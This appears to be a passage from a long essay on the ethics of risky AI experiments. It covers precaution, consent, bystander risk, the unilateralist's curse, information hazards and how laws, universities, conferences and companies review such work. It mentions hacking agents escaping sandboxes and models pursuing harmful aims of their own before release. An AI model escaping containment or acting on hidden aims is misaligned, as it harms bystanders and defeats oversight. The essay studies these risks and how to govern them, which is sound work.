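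Under the weak rule, a team planning to test a hacking agent couldn't refuse to install a cheap second barrier on the grounds that nobody had proved the agent would escape. Under the strong rule, the team couldn't start the test until it had shown that the agent wouldn't escape. Häggström puts the burden on developers to show before release that the risk is small. The columnist Koch reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly thinks developers should have to show that the risk of losing control is below a fixed threshold, much as with nuclear power.

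The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle "hopelessly vague" because it does not specify how much precaution is enough. He also finds it incoherent. Banning a technology can do harm by depriving people of its benefits, so a rule that requires proof of safety before any potentially harmful action would apply to the ban too. Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains.

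Aaronson's example is nuclear power. In the 1970s and 1980s, campaigners who were certain they were saving the world helped to make reactors slow and expensive to build, and countries burned more fossil fuel instead. Aaronson says the campaigners created the conditions for today's climate catastrophe. That is too much blame for one movement, given how cheap coal was, but he is right that their precautions harmed people they had not considered.

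Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. Suppose that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that with a superintelligence's medicine they would have 1,400. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises average life expectancy whenever:

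(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, which assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. At a risk close to 97%, Bostrom's patient is in the same position as the gambler who doubles the stake ten times. A rare success makes the average look good, but in nearly every case everyone dies.

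Bostrom doesn't present the 97% figure as a policy. His later models allow for people who would refuse a coin flip between death and twice the lifespan, and for safety research that makes a later launch less dangerous. In most of these models, a delay is worthwhile if the initial risk is high, though typically for a few years at most. In many, it is also worth pausing for months or a few years between building the system and fully releasing it, because researchers can learn fastest when they have the actual system to study. So even his argument for speed leaves time to deliberate just before the irreversible step.

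In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that Bostrom counts only people alive today, not future generations. He also thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it exposes a gap in Bostrom's argument, which calculates what would be good for people without asking whether they have consented.

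The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is also a weaker argument against deliberation than it seems. At that rate, a week's delay would mean about 1.2 million deaths, or 0.015% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a week of discussion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 6,700. A year's delay would have to lower it by about 0.8 percentage points. These thresholds assume that the launch would end all those deaths at once. Few AI experiments are the last step before a cure for ageing, so discussing one for a week usually means losing only a week's work.

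The other common objection is that a rival will go first. According to Fortune (2026), Russell said in February 2026 that he believed the head of every major AI company wanted to disarm, but that none could do so "unilaterally" because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Häggström answers that this explains the companies' behaviour without excusing it. He compares it to always betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betrayal but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He also doubts that China's leaders are any keener than America's to destroy the world.

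An experiment often adds risk even when a rival runs one too, contrary to what the objection assumes. If two laboratories each run an independent 2% risk, the total is nearly 4%, and either laboratory can cut it to 2% by abstaining. The objection is stronger when the harm can happen only once. For example, publishing a model's weights adds less danger if a competitor has already published those of a similar model. The objection is also stronger when a careful company would use its lead to make the next step safer, but the company should be able to say what it will do with the time its lead provides.

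Pauses can also backfire. Bostrom warns that work may move to less scrupulous developers, and that people who see a pause achieve nothing may refuse another when it would matter. He also worries that computing hardware could keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. These dangers are serious for a worldwide halt of unknown length, but much less so when one team pauses a single experiment for two weeks and has agreed what it wants to find out in that time.

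Sunstein's objection that precaution is vague is harder to answer if precaution means avoiding harm in general. Option value gives a more definite rule, which is that delay is justified for as long as the team expects to learn enough to outweigh what would be lost by waiting. The case for delay is strongest when the experiment is irreversible but the delay isn't. If waiting would also destroy something, as in METR's case, where programmers who work without AI are disappearing, the team has to count that loss too.

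### Experiments on right and wrong

People may also be unsure whether an act is wrong even when they can predict all its effects. A company might know exactly how widowers will react to a chatbot that imitates their wives and still not know whether it is wrong to offer them one.

In *Moral Experiments*, Rio Popper and Kaarel Hänni (2023) argue that people should sometimes do something in order to learn from it. Their example is a friend, Alice, who asks how she looks in an unflattering dress. You usually lie in these situations, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt, then thanks you and changes clothes. You predicted all of this, but you may still come away thinking that you should be honest more often.

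If you are already sure that an act is permissible, doing it will teach you little about whether it is. So an informative moral experiment must carry a real chance of doing wrong. Popper and Hänni call this a "local" wrong, one that would be wrong if it taught nobody anything. They think the lesson often justifies such a wrong because it improves later decisions. Someone who will face the same choice every day for 10,000 days gains far more from a lesson on the first day than on the last.

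That argument works badly for a choice that people face only once. If you will never advise anyone about a dress again, and nobody else will learn from what you did, you have no reason to experiment on Alice. Likewise, if an AI experiment is the last of its kind, finding out afterwards that it was wrong helps no one. Popper and Hänni accept that gaining moral information does not justify risking existential catastrophe, but they still want more moral experiments with AI now, while the stakes are lower.

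A natural objection is that it is wrong to harm somebody today so that you will treat other people better tomorrow. Popper and Hänni reply that you do harm either way, since without the lesson you will make worse choices later. But this assumes the later harm will happen, and often a researcher can avoid both harms by not running the experiments at all. Popper and Hänni also suggest learning from what other people have already done, though they think this teaches less.

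Thought experiments are safer, but Popper and Hänni doubt that people judge imagined cases as they would real ones. They cite a 2018 study by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, in which participants could let five mice receive an electric shock or redirect it to a single mouse. Those who believed the choice was real were more likely to redirect the shock than those who only imagined it. A committee discussing a hypothetical experiment may therefore misjudge how it would feel about a real one. The study also shows that researchers can sometimes learn about a moral choice without anyone doing the wrong involved, because the participants only had to believe that the mice were in danger.

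Popper and Hänni would either drop some ethics reviews in new fields such as AI or have reviewers take into account the moral information that an experiment could produce. They think the second option may be better. Reviewers would then need to ask who will face a similar choice later, and whether the researchers could learn the same thing from a case where they could still correct a mistake.

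## Who may accept the risk, and who should decide?

An experiment can seem worth its risk even though the people it endangers never agreed to it. The taxi driver in Häggström's example asks the passengers before trying to jump the drawbridge. By contrast, Häggström pointed out in August 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the world's eight billion people for permission to risk their lives.

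### Why everyone cannot have a veto

In medicine, consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. For example, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient is committing assault. Some philosophers apply the same idea to risk. As Wong explains in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, they think exposing people to serious danger without their consent is wrong unless something outweighs that wrong. It seems strange that only volunteers may refuse a risk when bystanders have as much to lose.

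The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson saw a problem with extending informed consent in this way. If everyone at risk has a veto, a single refusal can stop a bridge, a power station or an AI experiment, and almost no large project will go ahead. But people without a veto can't opt out, so they haven't given informed consent. Hansson adds that nobody can say exactly who is affected, and that asking for consent has people accept or reject a finished plan when they should have helped shape it.

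Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, considers what would happen if a trial's neighbours had the same rights as its volunteers. Almost any medical trial affects its neighbours, even if it only makes parking harder. With those rights, any neighbour could refuse, or withdraw halfway through, and the trial would have to stop. Vetoes can also conflict. Suppose that driving to work slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly raises the chance that your floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. You couldn't respect both vetoes if the pedestrian refused to let you drive and the neighbour refused to let you stay at home.

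One might exempt very small risks. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, accepts that rights seem to lose their force at tiny probabilities. But it notes that nobody has proposed a credible way to find the cut-off, and that setting one without considering the benefits would be odd.

### What could replace individual consent?

Wong considers what might count as consent to geoengineering, which could change the weather for everyone. *Explicit consent*, in which people say yes, is impossible to get, partly because future generations cannot answer. *Implied consent* is inferred from the risks people already accept. An AI company might argue that people who drive cars would accept an experiment no more dangerous than driving. This argument assumes that both risks can be measured on one scale and that people apply the same values to both. It also lets experts decide for everyone else. *Hypothetical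 consent* is the agreement reasonable people would give under fair conditions. Researchers can claim it without asking anyone, so it is unclear why it should bind people.

Wong does not choose between explicit consent and a decision by a legitimate institution, because the choice depends on what kind of democracy people want. Those who think citizens should take part directly in decisions tend to demand explicit consent, while supporters of representative government may be satisfied with the institution's decision.

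Steel takes the second view. In a democracy, voters choose the politicians who make the rules for research, so a researcher who follows those rules already has the community's permission. Consulting residents can still improve a study, but they don't need the power to stop it. This argument suits medical trials better than AI experiments. Medical trials have detailed rules, but a sandbox test usually falls outside the American rules on human subjects. The absence of a rule is weak evidence that voters approve. An escaped agent could also reach computers in other countries, whose people didn't elect the politicians who made the rules.

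Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. That is reasonable for a decision as large as whether to build superintelligence, but no country could hold an election about each experiment. Voters could at most choose the limits within which a smaller body judges individual cases.

Compensation is a more modest substitute. A laboratory that has to pay for whatever its agent breaks has a reason to be careful. But payment can't help someone who has died, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Nozick also observed in 1974 that people would fear some harms even if they knew they would be fully compensated.

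Hansson's own solution is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition, since pedestrians at risk from traffic also benefit from ambulances and deliveries. A hacking test would come closer to meeting it if the laboratory privately reported every security flaw the agent found, because the people whose computers the test endangered would get safer software. A test that only helped a company sell its product would be hard to justify in this way.

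Even genuine consent may not be enough to justify a risky experiment. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) reports that regulations set no upper limit on the risks consenting adults may take in research, but that most review committees consider some risks too high. A public vote would justify a reckless experiment even less, because the vote would also bind people who opposed the experiment.

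### What do researchers owe to bystanders?

Research ethicists have closely studied the risks to bystanders in *human challenge trials*, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. A volunteer may infect someone who never agreed to take part. An expert panel considered this danger in a proposed trial of Zika virus, which can spread through mosquitoes and sexual contact and cause severe birth defects. The panel concluded that bystander risks were reasonable only if researchers could reduce them to "near-zero", because bystanders generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent.

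The panel thought such a trial might be justifiable in principle, but not at that time. The Hastings Center explains that it was not clear the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the danger. Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, who served on the panel, write in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) that much existing regulation and ethics review deals poorly with bystander risk. The same year, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and colleagues called for a procedure to assess risks to people outside a study. Holly Fernandez Lynch, another member of the panel, finds it hard to reconcile the weaker protection of bystanders with the fact that they matter morally just as much as participants.

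Researchers who infect volunteers can reduce the risk to others by keeping the volunteers in hospital while they are contagious. Where some risk remains, they can monitor local infections and check the germs' genes to see whether the study's strain has spread, according to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*. An AI laboratory could similarly keep an agent in a sandbox and label its network traffic so that outsiders could trace an escape. Near-zero risk is a sensible default when bystanders don't know about the danger and can't avoid it, but it is too strict as a universal rule, since people impose more risk than that on one another whenever they drive.

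These debates concern medical research, but Mollen argues that companies and public bodies that test technology among the public should meet the same ethical standards as academic researchers. Their tests are not reliably safer than academic ones. For example, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Both kinds of test take place in the same streets and on the same websites, and universities also do research for commercial purposes. Mollen is less sure whether scientists' professional role gives them special duties, but doubts that it could justify much lower standards for everyone else.

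Unequal standards also make review easy to avoid. In a study published in 2014, Facebook altered how many positive or negative posts users saw, without their knowledge, to see whether this changed the mood of what they wrote. The Cornell University researchers who worked on the study asked their review board for approval, but the board decided that it didn't need to review the work because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen does not accuse them of evading review, but another team could do so by having a company collect the data first.

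The argument for equal standards could also support relaxing the rules for universities. Mollen thinks the case for stricter rules elsewhere is stronger, but concedes there is little evidence that ethics rules reduce harm. In *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen adds that companies can't simply copy the medical rules. A test in a public street affects whoever walks past, so the testers can't list their subjects or ask for their consent. Someone living in an experimental smart home may have to move out to withdraw. Independent review, public notice and an easy way to avoid the test are more practical than individual consent forms.

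### When any one group can go ahead

Even researchers who care only about the common good will run harmful experiments too often if each group decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but it took only one who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

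The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders have to estimate the value of an oil field, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. Likewise, when any group can run an experiment, the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

Suppose an experiment is harmful, and each of N groups independently has a probability p of misjudging it as good. The chance that at least one runs it is:

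P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each group independently has a 5% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five groups and 64% with twenty. The risk rises with the number of groups, even if no group becomes more reckless.

Requiring every group to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group then decides. In the table, five groups each have an assumed 5% chance of misjudging an experiment, whether it is harmful or good.

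| Rule | Chance that a harmful experiment goes ahead | Chance that a good experiment does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Any one group may run it** | 23% | less than 1 in a million |
| **A majority must agree** | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **All five must agree** | less than 1 in a million | 23% |

A majority vote does well because three groups have to make the same mistake for it to go wrong. But these figures hold only if the mistakes are independent, and AI laboratories read the same papers, use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of running a harmful experiment would be 5% under every rule.

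More realistically, some errors are shared and others are independent. Suppose all five groups have a 3% chance of being wrong for the same reason, and separate mistakes raise each group's total chance of error to 5%. If any one group may act, the chance that a harmful experiment goes ahead is 13%, compared with 23% if all errors were independent. With a majority vote, it is 3% instead of 0.1%. Shared errors therefore make the unilateralist's curse milder but voting much less effective, and adding more similar laboratories to the vote won't reduce the risk below 3%. For example, a vote among the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb could have missed the error in its predicted yield, because they had all overlooked the same thing.

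### How can a group avoid acting alone?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. People who could act alone for the common good, or block something alone, should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the curse. The paper describes three ways to follow the principle.

The most direct way to resolve a disagreement between laboratories is to share evidence and reasoning. If one laboratory knows that a sandbox has failed before, telling the others may end the disagreement. But the laboratories may not know about one another, and people with the same facts often still disagree.

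A group can also correct its own judgement without talking to anyone, by asking what the experiment would be worth if every other group had looked at it and decided against it, since that is the situation in which its own decision matters. In the paper's model, a group's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and experiments are on average neither good nor bad. A group on its own should act on any estimate above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is at least as large as the typical error.

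The remaining method is to let others decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A group may still believe its experiment is a good idea but agree not to run it without permission. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one party removes the curse, even an arbitrary one such as letting the tallest person decide. More acceptable rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or, if a vote is impossible, to act only if you think you would win one. National laws may not be enough, because the country with the most favourable view of an experiment will probably be the one to allow it.

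### Is the curse a real problem?

One objection is that sensible people already correct for this problem. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed similar reasoning by jurors in 1998. If the other groups run every experiment they favour, their inaction is evidence against this one, so you should hold back. But if every group always holds back, you learn nothing from their inaction and can trust your own judgement. The stable solution is for a group that favours the experiment to run it only some of the time.

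Suppose 15 groups each judge experiments correctly 75% of the time, and good and harmful experiments are equally common and matter equally. A group that favours an experiment should then run it with a probability of about 15%.

| How the groups decide | Chance that a harmful experiment goes ahead | Chance that a good experiment does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Each trusts its own judgement** | 99% | close to zero |
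| **Each allows for the others** | 43% | 18% |
| **They hold a majority vote** | 1.7% | 1.7% |

So rational caution helps a great deal, but voting helps far more. People are also unlikely to be this cautious. Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues found in 2003 that oil companies bidding for American offshore leases allowed for the winner's curse, but those companies had taken part in many auctions, while a laboratory facing an unrepeatable experiment has had no such practice.

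Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are there to catch the dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated fields and with new technologies. He wrote that future AI belonged in all three categories. By the same reasoning, the curse is a poor argument against routine AI experiments, because somebody can catch their mistakes later.

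*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the more basic objection that people who defied their contemporaries have done far more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. People already face strong pressure to conform, so a principle of conformity could slow progress even more.

In a 2013 draft of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing". They suggested that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, that humanity may have been lucky, or that acting alone may have helped because people were otherwise too obedient. If people are still too obedient, removing the unilateralist's curse could make things worse. In the published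 paper, they suggest that this is less likely in science today, where researchers win prizes for being first.

The historical examples also differ from most risky AI experiments. Tubman did not share the slaveholders' aims, whereas in the model everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about the facts. Semmelweis could have gone back to the old routine if handwashing had failed, but a laboratory that publishes a dangerous AI model's weights can't retract them. It also makes the choice for people who wanted no part in it. The case for acting alone is stronger when someone wants to expose a danger that a powerful group is hiding. The 2013 draft warns that conformity could help such groups act together, and gives a cartel of mafia bosses as an example.

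### Who should sit on the deciding body?

A vote among the groups that could run an experiment is simple to organise, but it leaves out almost everyone at risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three such groups, two of which favour a project even though nearly all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. They also point out that some people cannot run an experiment because they decided long ago it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among leading AI laboratories would leave out researchers who refused to join them because they thought the experiment was a bad idea.

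There is also an argument for denying a vote to some laboratories that could run the experiment. A laboratory that intends to go ahead whatever the result can use its vote to restrain the others without accepting any restraint itself. Laboratories should therefore have to promise to abide by the result before they get a vote.

Insiders' interests can also bias their judgment. Armstrong observes that the scientists who made flu viruses more transmissible relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, and defended their own field. They need not have been dishonest, since people who have spent years on a project tend to see its benefits clearly. In an AI company, their salaries and shares may depend on it too. A group with such incentives will more often mistake harmful experiments for good ones, and competitors with the same incentives will err in the same direction.

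Outsiders need experts, but they have good reason not to defer to them completely. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk for everyone else, so the public is not irrational to take it into account.

The best members are therefore people whose mistakes would have different causes. For a test of an agent on the live internet, a deciding body might include:

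- an AI researcher with no stake in the laboratory or its competitors;
- an engineer who runs the kind of system the agent could damage;
- somebody who has argued publicly against such tests;
- several members of the public, chosen by lot and given time to question the experts.

The team proposing the test should explain it and answer questions but not vote, which is how American review boards treat members with a conflict of interest. Public members can judge whether the chance of an escape is worth taking without estimating it themselves, as the residents of Cambridge did with recombinant DNA.

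### When discussion spreads the danger

Discussing an experiment can do harm if it reveals a dangerous method. This is an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and have to decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference. A group in this position can't freely consult others about whether to reveal the secret, because consulting them would reveal it.

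As with the unilateralist's curse, the risk of a leak grows with the number of people involved. If each person who learns of a method has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, a committee of 20 has a 64% chance of a leak. This is a reason to keep the committee small when the method is dangerous, even though a larger one might make a better decision.

Secrecy also has dangers, because it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes and lets insiders hide bad reasons. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff argued that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without public scrutiny, and that ending this mattered more than the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. UW Medicine's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* describes a proposal from Shah and colleagues to make an opinion on a challenge trial public to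 keep people's trust.

A committee can often publish its reasoning without the dangerous details. To decide whether a laboratory should retrain a model for hacking, most members need to know what the model might be able to do, how the laboratory will contain it and who could suffer if it escaped, but they do not need the training data. One or two independent specialists can inspect the data in confidence and tell the others whether the laboratory has described the danger accurately.

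## Who reviews AI experiments today?

Most AI experiments need permission only from the organisation running them. A laboratory that wants to test how well a new agent breaks into computers may still have to deal with a law, a university committee, a funder, a conference or its own safety staff. These checks apply at different times and can stop different things.

| Who reviews | When | What they can stop |
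|---|---|---|
| **US review boards** | Before the study | Research on human subjects that the government funds or regulates, or that an institution chooses to submit |
| **EU national authorities** | Before and during a real-world test | Tests of listed high-risk systems |
| **Chinese ethics committees** | Before the study | Research with ethical risks, including some without human subjects |
| **Funders with an ethics condition** | Before the money arrives | Projects that need the grant |
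| **Conferences and journals** | After the experiment | Publication |
| **Company safety teams** | Mostly before release | Whatever the company's leaders agree to stop |
| **Evaluators embedded in companies** | During development | Nothing directly, but they can warn and publish |

### What does the law cover?

An American company that pays for its own tests on people can usually run them without a review board's approval, but medical products are an exception. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for studies of these products, whoever pays, so a company testing an AI system that diagnoses cancer will often need a board's approval. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets states add protections. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state.

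Some companies ask for review anyway. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got approval from a commercial ethics board for a trial of whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They recorded their hypotheses in advance, obtained explicit consent and paid each participant $100. MIT's involvement probably helped, because American universities generally send their research on people to a board even when it has no federal funding.

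It is often unclear whether AI work counts as research on human subjects. A company improving its own product can say its work isn't research under the federal definition because it isn't seeking generalisable knowledge. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, has considered when gathering data for AI meets that definition and when the people in the data count as human subjects. It noted broad concern about harm to individuals and, perhaps more importantly, to groups, which rules designed to protect individual subjects handle badly. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether the rules should apply when developers reuse people's private information to build AI.

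The European Union's AI Act exempts most experiments but sets conditions for some. Article 2, which has applied since February 2025, exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The second exemption does not cover real-world testing, meaning temporary trials outside a laboratory or simulation. Articles 60 and 61 set the rules for such tests of high-risk systems and have applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

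Under the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, a company that wants to run such a test must, among other things:

- submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, although 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law says otherwise;
- obtain informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests, and let people withdraw at any time;
- finish within six months, or within a year if it explains why it needs longer;
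- make sure that people can reverse and disregard the system's decisions;
- fix the problem, suspend the test or end it after a serious incident.

Under the reversibility condition, a company may test software that ranks job applicants if the employer can discard the ranking, but not if the software sends rejections that nobody can take back. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* adds that the company must tell participants how to ask for a reversal.

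These rules cover a limited list of uses, such as hiring, education, credit and policing. An amendment published on EUR-Lex, in force since July 2026, added products such as medical devices and toys. Hacking agents are not on the list, so a laboratory can test one without Article 60 approval even if the agent might damage strangers' servers. The consent rule protects people who take part in a test, but bystanders harmed by the test have to rely on ordinary liability law.

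The amendment also postponed the main duties for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for others until August 2028. It postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk too, so lawyers may disagree about how far Article 60 binds testers before then. They already disagree about models that a company uses only internally. The Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service, which suggests that routine internal use could end the research exemption.

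China's rules are broader on paper. Its Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which took effect in December 2023, require companies as well as universities to set up ethics committees if their AI research involves sensitive questions. The committees must consider risks to public order and the environment even when a study has no human subjects. Some projects, including work on highly autonomous systems that make safety-critical decisions, also need a second review by outside experts. The committee that does the first review usually belongs to the organisation whose research it judges, which limits its independence.

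### Universities and funders

A university can demand more of its researchers than the law does. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, explained why university ethics committees were poorly prepared to review AI research. Drawing on earlier studies, workshops and interviews, it found that committee members were often unpaid and lacked training in AI. They used principles from medicine, which assume that researchers deal directly with their subjects, and many projects that used public datasets received no review. Committees also judged a project only once, before it began, although many harms appear later. The report recommended several rounds of review for high-risk projects, for instance when researchers collect data and again before they publish.

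*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the same problems. It reports on a workshop that the University of Oxford held in March 2024 to examine its own ethics review system. The participants thought existing committees were a good basis for reviewing AI but might be too slow. They suggested a panel of AI specialists whom committees could consult, and periodic reviews in case a team changed its methods after approval. Some warned against stricter scrutiny of a project merely because it uses AI. All the participants came from Oxford, and several sat on its committees, so their general approval of the system is weaker evidence than their complaints about it.

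Computer-security researchers face a problem more like that of AI laboratories, because they often probe systems that belong to strangers. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that review boards were the most common reason researchers gave for considering ethics, but seldom led them to think about it deeply. Some researchers outside the United States had no board to ask. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), researchers complained that boards were slow and did not understand their work. One board looked only for the usual problems of psychological research and overlooked the danger to people living under repressive governments. Interviews like these can't show how common such failures are.

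One well-known failure of review happened in 2020, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice. The university's review board decided that this was not research on human subjects. The maintainers felt that they had been experimented on, and in April 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the university.

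Having no ethics review board can also prevent useful research. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), nonprofits and companies often lack formal ethics review, which makes it hard for them to study people, especially when the research is risky. A policy manager at one nonprofit works around this by funding fellowships for students at universities, which have boards.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers risks that ordinary review boards leave out. Michael Bernstein and colleagues described it in 2021, after a year's trial with one of the university's large AI grant programmes. Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and how they will reduce those risks. A panel of academics from several disciplines comments and may ask for changes. Researchers can't receive the grant until they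 complete the process.

All of the roughly two dozen researchers surveyed were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. The survey doesn't show whether the changes researchers made prevented any harm. The method is promising because it happens before the experiment and doesn't depend on the legal definition of a human subject, but a company that funds its own experiments can't be forced to use it.

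### Two experiments on unsuspecting users

Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 to study users' moods. It hid some posts with positive words from one group, some posts with negative words from another, and posts at random from control groups. In the two experimental groups, each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time the user viewed their feed, depending on the user. Software counted the emotional words in people's own posts. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

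Cornell University's board did not review Facebook's study. Facebook relied on its users' agreement to its data policy, which did not mention research until four months after the experiment. After a public outcry, the journal that had published the study expressed concern about the lack of informed consent but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules. Later that year, Facebook introduced stricter internal review for sensitive research.

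Facebook could alter people's feeds again, but it could not repeat the study under the same conditions, because many users had heard about it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that journals routinely waive board approval for industry research, so companies can publish studies that independent scientists could not ethically replicate.

The University of Zurich's experiment did more obvious damage to the community it studied. The researchers wanted to test whether AI could change people's minds in real arguments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some comments responded only to the post. For others, the researchers first used a model to guess the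 person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A third kind imitated comments that had won deltas. The AI sometimes posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) notes that the researchers neither told Reddit nor asked its users for consent. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

A faculty ethics committee examined the plan in April 2024. It warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the team to justify its approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators say the team later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee. American rules would have required a board to approve that change in advance.

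The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the members in April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. A draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. Other researchers now have little chance to check that result in the same community, because the members originally believed they were arguing with people, while a second study would partly measure how they treat suspected bots.

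The researchers argued that persuasive bots were a serious danger and that warning people would have spoiled the test. A warning could indeed have affected the results, since people who know they are in a study may be harder or easier to persuade. But OpenAI had already tested its models on old posts from the same Reddit forum by paying evaluators to rate the replies, without posting any of them. *Public Discourse Sandbox* proposes another option, an artificial forum where people agree to take part. Both methods are less realistic, but researchers can repeat them, and a committee with the power to refuse the experiment could have required the researchers to try them first.

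### Conferences see the experiment last

Researchers have usually finished an experiment by the time they submit the paper to a conference. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, makes authors fill in a checklist. In one item, they report whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether a review board approved the work. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) reproduces this item and answers "NA", for "not applicable". *TherapyGym* (2026), which tests therapy chatbots, gives the same answer because the two practitioners who rated the conversations were also co-authors.

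A team whose agent had escaped its sandbox could give that answer too, because the question covers only study participants. Other checklist items cover effects on society and safeguards for releasing dangerous models, but teams also complete these only after the work is done.

Security conferences have gone further. Two of the main ones, S&P and USENIX, have had research ethics committees since 2022, and a third, NDSS, followed in 2025, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). In 2025, USENIX also began requiring an ethics section in every paper. These checks can have some effect before an experiment starts, because a researcher who expects them has a reason to plan a safer one, but they matter much less to a company that doesn't need to publish.

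### Inside the companies

Many AI companies have a *safety framework*, a policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the protections it needs. For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as hacking. The framework also requires safeguards during development, but only at the "Critical" level, where a model could open up unprecedented ways of causing severe harm. The company's leaders make the decisions, with advice from a group of internal safety staff.

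This timing makes sense if most of the danger comes from customers, but it works less well for experiments, because the company has to train and test a model to find out which level it has reached. METR argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, since someone could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could pursue harmful aims of its own.

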